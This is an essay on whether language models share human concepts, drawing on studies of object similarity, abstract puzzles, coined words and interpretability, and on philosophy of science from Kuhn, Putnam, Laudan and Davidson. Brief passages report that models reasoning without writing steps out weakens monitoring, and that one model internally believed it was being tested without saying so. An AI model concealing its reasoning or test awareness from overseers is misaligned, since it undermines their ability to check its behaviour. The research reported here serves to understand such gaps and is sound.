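Words also record only some of what people notice. Hewitt and colleagues point out that new words appear all the time but only some survive. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, and a listener would learn nothing from a word that applied to everything. Words that last, such as "doomscroll", come up often enough to be worth learning and are specific enough to be informative.

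The argument sets no upper limit on the distinctions a model can make. A text predictor may also keep distinctions that have no word, such as differences in punctuation habits that help it tell one author from another.

A learner can have a concept without relying on it. Most people can read Roman numerals, but hardly anyone uses them for long division. Similarly, a model might use human concepts to predict what people will say but use something else to solve problems.

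Even when a model and a person use the same concept, they may process it differently. In "The students enrolled in the program submit a project", the verb "submit" agrees with "students", not with the nearer noun "program". People find such sentences harder as more nouns come between the subject and its verb. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which the larger of two versions of the language model Chinchilla did better than people on almost all sentences of this kind. Both the model and people have to distinguish singular from plural, but the model can keep the whole sentence available, while people have limited memory.

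### The odd one out

Psychologists often study concepts by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. Given a strawberry, a fire engine and a grey van, someone who groups them by kind will pick the strawberry, and someone who groups them by colour will pick the van.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put about 4.7 million of these questions to each of two models. The questions covered 1,854 everyday objects, and 12,340 people had already answered them. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. For each model and for the human group, the researchers then looked for 66 dimensions, such as "food-related", that best explained the choices.

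Thirty-one of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human one. This is a lenient threshold, since two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. But the researchers could clearly label 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions and 57 of Gemini's, compared with 62 of the human ones. The same procedure produced nothing interpretable from random representations, so the method alone doesn't explain why the models' dimensions were readable.

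Many of the differences were refinements. For example, ChatGPT had separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks, and for wild animals and livestock, where people's dimensions were broader. Gemini's "insect-related" dimension, one of the differences that were not refinements, combined parts of two human dimensions, "animal-related" and "disgusting".

ChatGPT had no dimensions for colour or shape, such as the "red", "white" and "tubular" dimensions found in people. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a similar gap when they compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. Training on human language seems least effective at keeping machine concepts human when those concepts depend most on having a body.

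ChatGPT can state that strawberries are red, but it didn't use colour when choosing the odd one out. Du and colleagues suggest that mentioning a property such as "red" in the prompt can bring a model's choices closer to people's. Some of the Wisconsin fishermen likewise sorted by habitat only when asked to.

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) is a newer study that covers far more models. The researchers asked 77 open models 35,000 similarity questions each about 128 objects. They used each model's answers to arrange the objects in a space, with similar ones close together, and measured how much of the human arrangement this could explain. Scores ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Larger models tended to score higher, but size made no clear difference once the researchers controlled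 for other features, such as layer width.

The best predictor of human-likeness was instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning may make a model's concepts more human, or it may only make the model better at answering similarity questions, since a model that follows instructions badly will give muddled answers whatever its concepts are like. The models' scores on a test of instruction-following correlated with their human-likeness (r = 0.68), which is consistent with the second explanation.

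Other researchers have compared models with brain activity as well as behaviour. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations learned only by predicting text can predict both human judgments and brain activity patterns. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, models based on language models best explained people's similarity judgments.

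Together these studies are good evidence that language models have many of our concepts, but they provide much less evidence about whether the models also have concepts that we don't. Every object in Du's and Studdiford's experiments has an English name, and a question about lions and banjos gives a model no reason to use a category that people lack.

### Robins and penguins

Two learners can agree on which things are birds but disagree on which birds are typical. People consider a robin more typical than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do too, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic experiments of the 1970s. They used the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words.

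The researchers first sorted the embeddings from more than 40 models into as many groups as there were human categories. At each model's best layer, agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. The researchers also tracked OLMo-7B through training. Its agreement rose to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps and then kept rising slowly, so further training on text did not make its categories less like ours.

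The models did much worse on typicality. If a model represents robins as more typical birds than penguins, its embedding of "robin" should be closer to its embedding of "bird" than "penguin" is. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2, though BERT reached 0.38.

Shani and colleagues then compared how efficiently models and people compress the items, using a relative of the information bottleneck. They scored each way of sorting the items X into categories C by

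L = I(X;C) + β × spread

The first term is the amount of detail the categories hold, which is smaller when they are broad. The spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. A low score means the categories are few and tight. The models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. The researchers conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that look inefficient but help with flexible reasoning.

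This comparison favours the models. The researchers formed the models' groups with k-means, which works by reducing this same spread. People formed their categories without reference to the models' embeddings, so human categories would probably show more spread than the k-means groups even if a model's concepts were fully human.

The result on typicality is harder to explain away, but it depends on treating distance between embeddings as similarity. Du and colleagues compared that method with asking the models directly. For the open model Qwen2-VL, similarities based on its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those based on its embeddings correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the two methods gave almost the same result (0.51 and 0.49). Distance may be a crude measure of what Qwen2-VL treats as similar. Or its answers may be more human than the categories it uses internally, as we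 would expect of a system that has our concepts available but does much of its processing with others.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Puzzles are a better test of which concepts a model uses, because it has to use some concept to find the answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, which is built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

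The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the main test they received the grids as text, with a number from 0 to 9 standing for each colour, and could write and run code. They had to give both the finished grid and the rule. On this test o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% people solved in an earlier study.

The researchers then read the rules. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or that worked without using the intended concept, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and give the second smallest of them. This produced the right answer only because of which numbers happened to stand for the colours. The models' rules were also less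 likely than people's to name objects, with words like "shape" and "line", and more likely to contain words like "cell", "row" and "value".

The comparison is not quite fair, because the people saw pictures rather than numbers. Nobody looking at a row of colours could notice which one has the second-smallest number, and people who received the puzzles as numbers might use the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They also couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules behind correct answers, so the 7% may be too low.

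When the models received pictures, they solved far fewer puzzles, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. For o3, 40.0% of the rules were the intended ones but only 29.2% of the grids were correct, so judging it by its grids alone would underestimate its concepts.

The models were also inconsistent. The researchers gave them text versions of 48 of the puzzles three times each, and a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model that misses the intended idea on one attempt may find it on the next. This fits the view that these models have the human concept but don't use it reliably.

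People can still understand the models' rules. Claude's rule about the second-smallest number, for example, is odd but easy to follow. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### What could loosen the anchor

Training a model to predict human text favours human concepts, but developers now also train models in other ways. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, for example, a model receives a reward if its answer to a maths problem is correct or its program passes a test. The reward doesn't depend on which concepts the model used, so long training of this kind could favour an unfamiliar concept if it works better than a human one.

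Studdiford and colleagues measured human-likeness before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in a small set of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Two earlier stages, in which the models learned from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers, had made them more human-like. Reinforcement learning changed little. This is mildly reassuring, but rewarding a model for solving maths problems probably has little effect on how it groups lions and banjos, so measuring its mathematical concepts would be more informative.

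Human language could also constrain machine concepts less if models stop reasoning in words. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so each written step has to use human vocabulary. Steps that stay inside the network as patterns of activity don't have to fit any words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings concern how much reasoning goes unwritten, and that reasoning could still use ordinary concepts.

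Some of the concepts that language models learn are human ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that turns activity in the middle of a network into a list of words or word fragments. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. At least some of the steps a model doesn't write out therefore correspond to words we know. But the lens can only output existing words, so it can't show us a concept that we have no word for.

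Finally, models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Lappin describes a study in which people and five models wrote stories about the same sequences of film images. The researchers measured how well a model could predict each story using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between at each point. For Qwen3-VL, the perplexity was 13.6 for the human stories and between 3.1 and 4.3 for those by other models. Model-written text may therefore be a narrower sample of language, in which rare distinctions appear less often. This evidence is indirect because the study measured the text, not the concepts of a model trained on it.

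### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. They argue that superhuman systems will, by definition, do things we don't know how to do. But superhuman performance doesn't have to come from new concepts, as with AlphaGo's 37th move. They also point to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that people consider meaningless but completely alter a model's response. Such examples are better evidence that models respond to distinctions we don't make.

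One proposal is to coin words for machine concepts, partly so that people don't mistake them for human ones. In 2017, OpenAI found a single neuron whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". A newly coined name would have reminded people that what the neuron tracked might differ from what they meant by sentiment.

To create a word, the researchers add it to a model's vocabulary and adjust only the word's embedding until prompts that contain it produce the desired kind of answer. In one experiment, Google's model Gemma rated its own answers out of five, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-rated answers, intending the word to capture what Gemma counts as good. Requests for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense got an average rating of 3.8, and requests for the opposite got 3.2.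 This difference is small, but the researchers also learned something about Gemma's standards when it refused, on safety grounds, to give an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for the language model Gemma. The words stood for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the word moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. When asked what the words meant, Gemma could describe them in English, although it had never seen a definition of them. When the researchers replaced the words in the prompt with Gemma's longer descriptions, its answers still moved 83% of the way.

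One-word synonyms worked less well, but Gemma gave a revealing one, "lack", for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of responses from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. "A lack answer" means nothing to a person, and the researchers call such words "machine-only synonyms".

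A familiar English word can have a meaning that models share but people don't. If models learn such meanings from each other's writing, training on model-written text could give the same words different meanings for them.

Most of the concepts in these experiments were human concepts that the researchers wanted to teach a machine. The main exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma learned to respond to this word, though giving it examples in the prompt generally failed. People can use the word to get such answers without knowing what the answers have in common, so a new word can give people control over a concept they don't yet understand and perhaps never will.

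### Reading a network's activity as text

Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to put a model's internal activity into words. They train two copies of the model they want to study. The first learns to turn a pattern of internal activity into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being clear to people or faithful to what the model is doing.

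The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. Some indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it had not said so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. The descriptions therefore contain information about the model.

But a readable translation doesn't settle whether the concept is human, because the method produces ordinary words whatever it is describing. If a model had a concept that only partly overlapped with "suspicion", the description might still use that word, just as "prophage" seemed a good name for the Evo 2 feature until researchers tested the feature on more genomes. The two copies might also rely on machine-only meanings, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack". Anything the description leaves out appears only as reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret.

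Paraphrasing would help detect private meanings. If someone rewrites a description in words that mean the same to people, the second copy should still be able to rebuild the activity. If it can't, the original wording contained something human readers were missing. A description that passed could still be too vague, so people would also need to use it to predict when the same activity will appear in new text.

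## Incommensurability and convergent realism

Familiar words can hide an unfamiliar concept even when a person wrote them. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gives the example of Aristotle's physics, parts of which seem like nonsense until the reader learns that the word usually translated as "motion" covers every change from one state to another, including an acorn growing into an oak. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about what such cases show. Some think scientific concepts can change so much that the old ones have no exact translation, while others think successful sciences converge on the same things. The dispute is relevant to machines because scientists have also had to revise their concepts as their data, instruments and methods of calculation improved.

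### Old words in a new theory

In 1962, Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each described successive theories as "incommensurable". They took the word from mathematics, where it applies to the side and diagonal of a square, because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalls that both thought terms like "force" and "element" often change their meaning with the theory. They claimed that when this happens, nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

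In some of these changes, the new categories cut across the old ones. Before Copernicus, astronomers classed the Sun and Mars as planets but not the Earth, whereas modern astronomers class the Earth with Mars and leave out the Sun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* attributes the failures of translation that Kuhn later emphasised to this kind of cross-classification. Yet the old meaning of "planet" is easy to explain as, roughly, "a body that wanders against the background of the stars".

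Kuhn saw a problem here because he accepted what McDonough (2003) calls the "no-overlap principle", under which two terms for kinds may not overlap in what they refer to unless one kind contains the other. A speaker who follows it can't use the old "planet" together with the modern vocabulary. But Khalidi's examples of natural kinds that cut across one another, if they are genuine, count against the principle. Cross-cutting alone is therefore a weak reason to expect concepts that people can't translate.

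Kuhn has a better argument, about terms that people can only learn together. Physics students learn Newton's "mass" through the laws that use it, rather than from a definition. One way to teach it starts by measuring forces with a spring balance. Students are then given Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) as a description of how bodies move, and they use it to measure mass. They learn the law of gravity later, as a discovery. Another way starts with the law of gravity and uses that to measure mass, so the second law becomes the discovery.

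Students taught in these two ways will agree about every ordinary case. But if the Moon strayed from its predicted path, the first group would consider changing the law of gravity and the second group Newton's second law, because each group has built the law it would keep into what it means by "mass". If both laws turn out to need changing, neither group can describe the situation without changing its vocabulary.

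Feyerabend gives a simpler example. People once objected that if the Earth were round, anyone on the far side would fall off. They used "down" to mean one direction that was the same everywhere in space. Newton's physics has no such direction, so someone who accepts it can't keep using the word that way to describe anything real.

It is still easy to understand what those people meant, and Kuhn would agree. He thought that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another. But he thought people do this by learning the other language, and that even someone who knows both languages may be unable to translate between them.

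### Successful theories and the things they name

Richard Boyd and Hilary Putnam defended the opposing view, convergent realism, which Laudan (1981) describes and then attacks in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. According to this view, theories in mature sciences are typically close to the truth, and newer ones are closer than older ones. Their central terms refer to things that exist. New theories keep the relations and referents of the old ones as limiting cases and explain why the old ones worked. Realists argue that this is the best explanation for the success of science, which Putnam thought would otherwise be a miracle.

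A term can refer to something real even if its users have many false beliefs about it. On Putnam's charitable test, a term refers if something in the world approximately fits its users' description. Niels Bohr's "electron" passes this test, although his early theory made false claims about electrons.

Putnam also argued that a word like "gold" gets its reference from samples. People pick out some pieces of gold, and from then on the word refers to whatever is the same kind of substance. Ancient goldsmiths and modern chemists are therefore talking about the same element, even though the goldsmiths had never heard of atomic numbers.

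Kuhn accepts that this nearly works for gold but argues that it fails for water. "H₂O" includes ice and steam, while for chemists in 1750 water was essentially a liquid. To pick out what they called water, we have to combine two properties, being H₂O and being liquid. We then have to decide which properties matter, a decision that Putnam's use of samples was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Newton's mass and Einstein's

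The concept of mass shows how much the two views really disagree about. In Newton's physics, a body has the same mass for every observer, and when bodies combine, their masses add up. A body with mass m and velocity v has momentum mv. In Einstein's physics, its momentum is

p = mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Physicists can use "mass" for m alone, which is the rest mass, or for m divided by the square root, which is the relativistic mass.

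Suppose two lumps of clay, each with a rest mass of one kilogram, collide head-on and stick together, each moving at 60% of the speed of light. At that speed √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8, so each lump has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. If no energy escapes, the combined lump sits still with a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms, because the energy of motion has turned into heat. This is more than the sum of the two original rest masses. It does equal the sum of the relativistic masses, but those depend on the observer. For someone moving at the original velocity of one of the lumps, the total is 3.125 kilograms.

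Neither relativistic mass nor rest mass has both of the properties that Newton's mass had. At everyday speeds, the two differ too little to notice. For a one-tonne car travelling at 30 metres per second, the difference is about five billionths of a gram.

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, denies that Newton's laws are simply Einstein's laws for slow objects. Assuming low speeds turns Einstein's equations into ones that look like Newton's, but the symbols still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. Feyerabend adds that mass changed from a property of the body to a relation between the body and a frame of reference. He argues that measurements of the two kinds of mass agree at low speeds but aren't measurements of the same thing.

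A convergent realist would expect this close agreement if Newton's theory was approximately true, and Putnam counts Newton's "mass" as a term that refers. In 1973, the philosopher Hartry Field suggested as a compromise that Newton's word referred partly to each of the two later quantities. The philosopher Kyoung-Eun Yang (2021) argues that the case doesn't support incommensurability at all, and cites Einstein's view that general relativity "modified Newton's theory only slightly".

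Both sides accept the same equations, so much of the disagreement is about how exact a translation has to be. An engineer can replace Newton's mass with either of Einstein's without running into trouble. But the replacement works only within limits that nobody could have known before Einstein. Kuhn points out that an old theory becomes a special case of a new one only in hindsight, with the new theory as a guide. The better theory thus shows where the old concept works, but the old theory doesn't help in this way with the new concepts. The translation theorem favours the same direction, from human concepts to those of a stronger model. However, it assumes that both make the same predictions, and Newton's and Einstein's theories do not.

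### Could a whole scheme be untranslatable?

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that talk of radically different schemes makes sense. He notes that Kuhn is brilliant at using modern language to describe what things were like before a scientific revolution. Kuhn's distinction between translating a language and learning it partly answers this objection, because a historian can teach readers the old terms along the way.

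Davidson's main argument is against the idea of a conceptual scheme that we couldn't translate at all. Such a scheme would have to be largely true, but we don't understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true apart from translating it. We can say that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, but only because we know what the German means. If we could translate none of a speaker's sounds, we would have no reason to think they were a language.

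Davidson then considers partial failures. Suppose a friend sees a two-masted boat called a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use the word differently. We can interpret him only by assuming that he is right about most things. Davidson argues that when disagreements remain, no evidence can force us to decide whether they are about the facts or the concepts.

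Davidson ties having a conceptual scheme to having a language, so his argument doesn't apply directly to a chess program or a protein model. People can check that such a system succeeds without translating its internal states, but they check it against moves, amino acids and other things they already understand, so they and the system deal with some of the same things. This makes it hard to believe that a machine mind could be wholly untranslatable, at least when people can recognise the system's success. It doesn't rule out individual concepts that are alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because Davidson accepts that local failures of translation make sense when most of the rest translates.

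### Theories that worked and named nothing

Laudan gives two kinds of counterexample to the realists' link between success and reference. Some theories failed even though, by Putnam's test, they referred to real things. In the eighteenth century, the theory of chemical atoms did so badly that most chemists abandoned it, and Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift failed for about thirty years. Other theories succeeded for a time although their central terms referred to nothing. Laudan's list of these, which Psillos reproduces, includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, vital forces, phlogiston, and caloric, a supposed fluid of heat.

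Phlogiston was a substance that bodies were supposed to release when they burned. Kuhn explains that it accounted for a good deal, including why metals were more alike than their ores, since every metal was thought to contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's theory, which replaced it, held that burning bodies take up oxygen instead. But *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* points out that Lavoisier also relied on caloric, which was just as hypothetical as phlogiston. A chemist in 1790 who believed that the terms of the most successful theory referred to real things would have been right about oxygen but wrong about caloric.

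John Worrall answered in 1989 that structure survives even when the supposed entities don't. Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all space. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced this vibration with changes in an electromagnetic field, but Fresnel's equations for how much light a glass surface reflects carried over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes Worrall's conclusion that the continuity was "one of form or structure".

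The same approach helps with phlogiston. Supporters of the phlogiston and oxygen theories both treated burning and the rusting of metals as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse, but they disagreed about whether something left the metal or joined it. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms did refer. "Dephlogisticated air", for example, was Joseph Priestley's name for the gas we call oxygen.

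However, knowing only structure may tell us too little. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that if we know only that some relations with a certain structure hold among a set of things, we know little more than how many things there are, because we can define relations with that structure over any set of the right size. To learn more, we have to connect at least part of the structure to things we can identify. Stanford (2003) calls the leading replies to Laudan, including Worrall's, "Pyrrhic victories".

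### Green, grue and rabbits

Neither the realists nor Kuhn can rely on data alone to choose between categories. In 1955, Nelson Goodman illustrated why with an invented colour. Suppose we call something "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they predict different colours for emeralds first seen from 2050 onward.

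The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it more artificial than "green". If we define "bleen" in the same way with the colours swapped, someone who grew up with these words would also need a date to define "green", as grue if first observed before 2050 and otherwise bleen. The definitions are symmetrical, like those of "heavy" and "matched" for the robots' objects. Claude's rule about the second-smallest number in the ConceptARC puzzle is a practical example of the problem, because it would fail if someone renumbered the colours.

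W. V. O. Quine raised a related problem about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at one is pointing at the others. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do, and that there would be no fact about which manual is correct. Kuhn thought that most of Quine's arguments equally support the opposite conclusion, that there is often no correct translation at all.

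David Lewis replied to such puzzles in the 1980s by arguing that some properties are more natural than others. The most natural are those of fundamental physics, perhaps including mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of these. Green is more natural than grue because the definition of "grue" needs green, blue and a date.

Lewis's ranking gives learners natural properties to converge on, but it may not single out one set of colours. A definition of "green" in terms of physics is itself very long, because it has to describe which mixtures of wavelengths affect human receptors in a certain way. The colours of a machine whose three receptors differed from ours might have definitions of about the same length, so naturalness could rule out "grue" and still leave many sets of colours. The ranking also doesn't explain why a learner would find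 the natural properties. To find them, the learner needs some preference for simple models, perhaps because its capacity is limited.

### What a network's features are about

These old problems now come up when researchers say what a neural network represents. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that networks come to arrange their inputs in similar ways because they are all approximating one underlying reality. They linked it to convergent realism. Landau and Keren (2026) object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that two networks can be similar without our knowing what either represents.

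Their main argument uses Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". Suppose that seeing a dog causes a certain state in someone's brain, and that seeing a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. We want to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse caused an error. But if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and there was no error. The correlation between the state and its causes is the same under both interpretations, so it can't determine which one is correct.

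Two networks can share a feature without this showing what the feature represents. For example, a feature in Evo 2 thought to represent prophages was sometimes active elsewhere. Finding exactly the same feature in another network would not settle whether that activity was an error. Likewise, two image models might both place photographs of dogs close together because of the dogs, the fur or the lawns behind them.

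Landau and Keren suggest looking at what a state is for. On the theories of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and this function comes from the system's history. The usual counterexample is Davidson's "Swampman", an exact copy of a person created by a chance lightning strike. The copy has no history, so on these theories its thoughts are about nothing. Nicholas Shea's version allows functions to arise through learning and feedback as well as evolution, so a trained network's states could represent things. What they represent would then depend on how later parts of the network use them and whether this helps the network succeed.

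This gives researchers an advantage over Davidson's listener, who couldn't look inside his friend's head. Researchers can change the activity of the prophage feature and see which of Evo 2's predictions change. If the network uses the feature to predict letters typical of viral DNA wherever they occur, its activity outside prophages needn't be an error. Some of Quine's problem would remain, because "viral DNA" and "DNA with the statistics of viral DNA" might describe the feature's function equally well.

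Landau and Keren's paper contains no experiments, and its conclusion is limited. They accept that networks may develop similar useful structures, though they note a 2026 finding that many of the reported similarities disappear after correcting for chance. They deny that similarity alone shows that networks are converging on reality. The part of the convergence claim that survives their argument resembles Worrall's position. Newman's objection is less damaging here than in physics because researchers know which picture or sentence produced each point in the structure, though they may not know which property of the picture determined the point's position.

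### When a machine has the concept first

Suppose a machine finds a useful concept that no person has yet formed. On Putnam's account, people could name it before they understood it. They would collect samples that activate a feature in the network, use a new word for whatever the samples share, and investigate later. Hewitt and colleagues' word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability already works somewhat like this. But Laudan's list is a warning that the samples may have nothing in common except their effect on the network, and the network's good results wouldn't rule that out.

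Davidson's argument suggests that people would be able to partly translate a machine's concepts. A familiar word or a short description would fit most cases, and people could describe the exceptions using concepts they share with the machine. They would often be unable to tell whether an exception was an error or a difference in meaning.

If Kuhn is right, people could learn the concept as part of a second language, without being able to define it in their own. The grandmasters who learned concepts from AlphaZero are an encouraging precedent. People would need varied examples and would have to learn several related concepts at once, so researchers who explain a network's features one at a time may underestimate what people can learn, like a teacher who tried to explain "mass" without mentioning force.

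Worrall's view allows for a more modest result, in which people know the equations that connect a machine's variables but not what the variables stand for. The network trained on video of a double pendulum came close to this. But researchers could partly translate its variables into familiar ones, so knowing only the structure may be temporary.

Of these accounts, Kuhn's offers the most hope for Olah's microscope, but he based it only on languages that people invented. Newton's mechanics adds only three main terms to what students already know, and they can learn them in a school course. We can't tell from the history of science whether anyone could learn three hundred terms that all depend on one another.

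## Whether neural networks grow alike as they scale

Landau and Keren argued that two networks could resemble each other without our knowing what either represents. Whether networks do come to resemble each other is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer by measurement. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they increasingly do, even when their objectives and kinds of data differ, because they all model the same reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and captions are like two sets of shadows, and a network that learns enough from either set should form the same representation of the objects that cast them.

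Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to grow more alike as they scale. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer that a network can use. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows stronger with size.

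The argument from size and the example of the bins seem to clash because they rest on different assumptions. Huh and colleagues assume a single best representation that small networks fail to reach, while in the bins example each capacity has its own best scheme, so room for one more bin moved every boundary. Two very large networks could therefore become more like each other and less like us, because both are free of the limits that force smaller learners to use coarser categories.

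Huh and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for an idealised world made up of separate events. The network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs chosen at random. If it does this perfectly, the similarity between its representations of observations a and b is

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + a constant

where P(a | b) is the probability of a occurring near b, and P(a) is its probability in general. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption, two pictures occur together as often as their captions do. Networks trained on either will then end up with the same similarities.

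Real observations are not one-to-one like this. For example, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", a case Huh and colleagues credit to a reviewer. They suggest that when networks are trained on different kinds of data, how similar they can become is limited by the information the data share. They also allow that narrow systems, such as one for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane, may have little in common. They note that networks may be growing alike partly because researchers want to build human-like systems and use similar hardware.

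### Ten nearest neighbours

To compare a vision network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The vision network represents each image as a list of numbers, and the language model does the same for each caption. For each image, the researchers find the k other images with the most similar representations, and then do the same for its caption. With n image–caption pairs, the score is

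(1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of neighbours for pair i. With k = 10, if two of a lighthouse photograph's ten neighbours are also among its caption's ten, that pair scores 0.2. Identical sets would score 1.

Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that could solve more tasks were also more alike. But the highest score between images and captions was only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

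Two unrelated networks would share some neighbours by luck. Each item has n − 1 possible neighbours, so the expected score is k/(n − 1), here 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. A score of 0.16 is about 16 times as high, so the overlap is more than luck, though the networks still don't share most neighbours.

### How size inflates similarity

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how closely the similarities between all pairs of items in one network match those in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

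One cause is width, the number of values a network uses to represent an item. With many values and few items, some values in one network will match values in the other by chance, and CKA adds up these matches. For unrelated networks of width d compared on n items, the score expected by chance grows with d/n, which went as high as 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated. The chance level for shared neighbours depends only on n and the number of neighbours counted, k, so width barely affects it.

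Depth also inflates the similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. Chance alone will usually make the highest of 2,304 scores higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and repeat the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes

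max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For example, if s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the calibrated score is about 0.17.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86 before calibration but only 0.45 after. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity after calibration, so the networks didn't agree on distances even among close neighbours.

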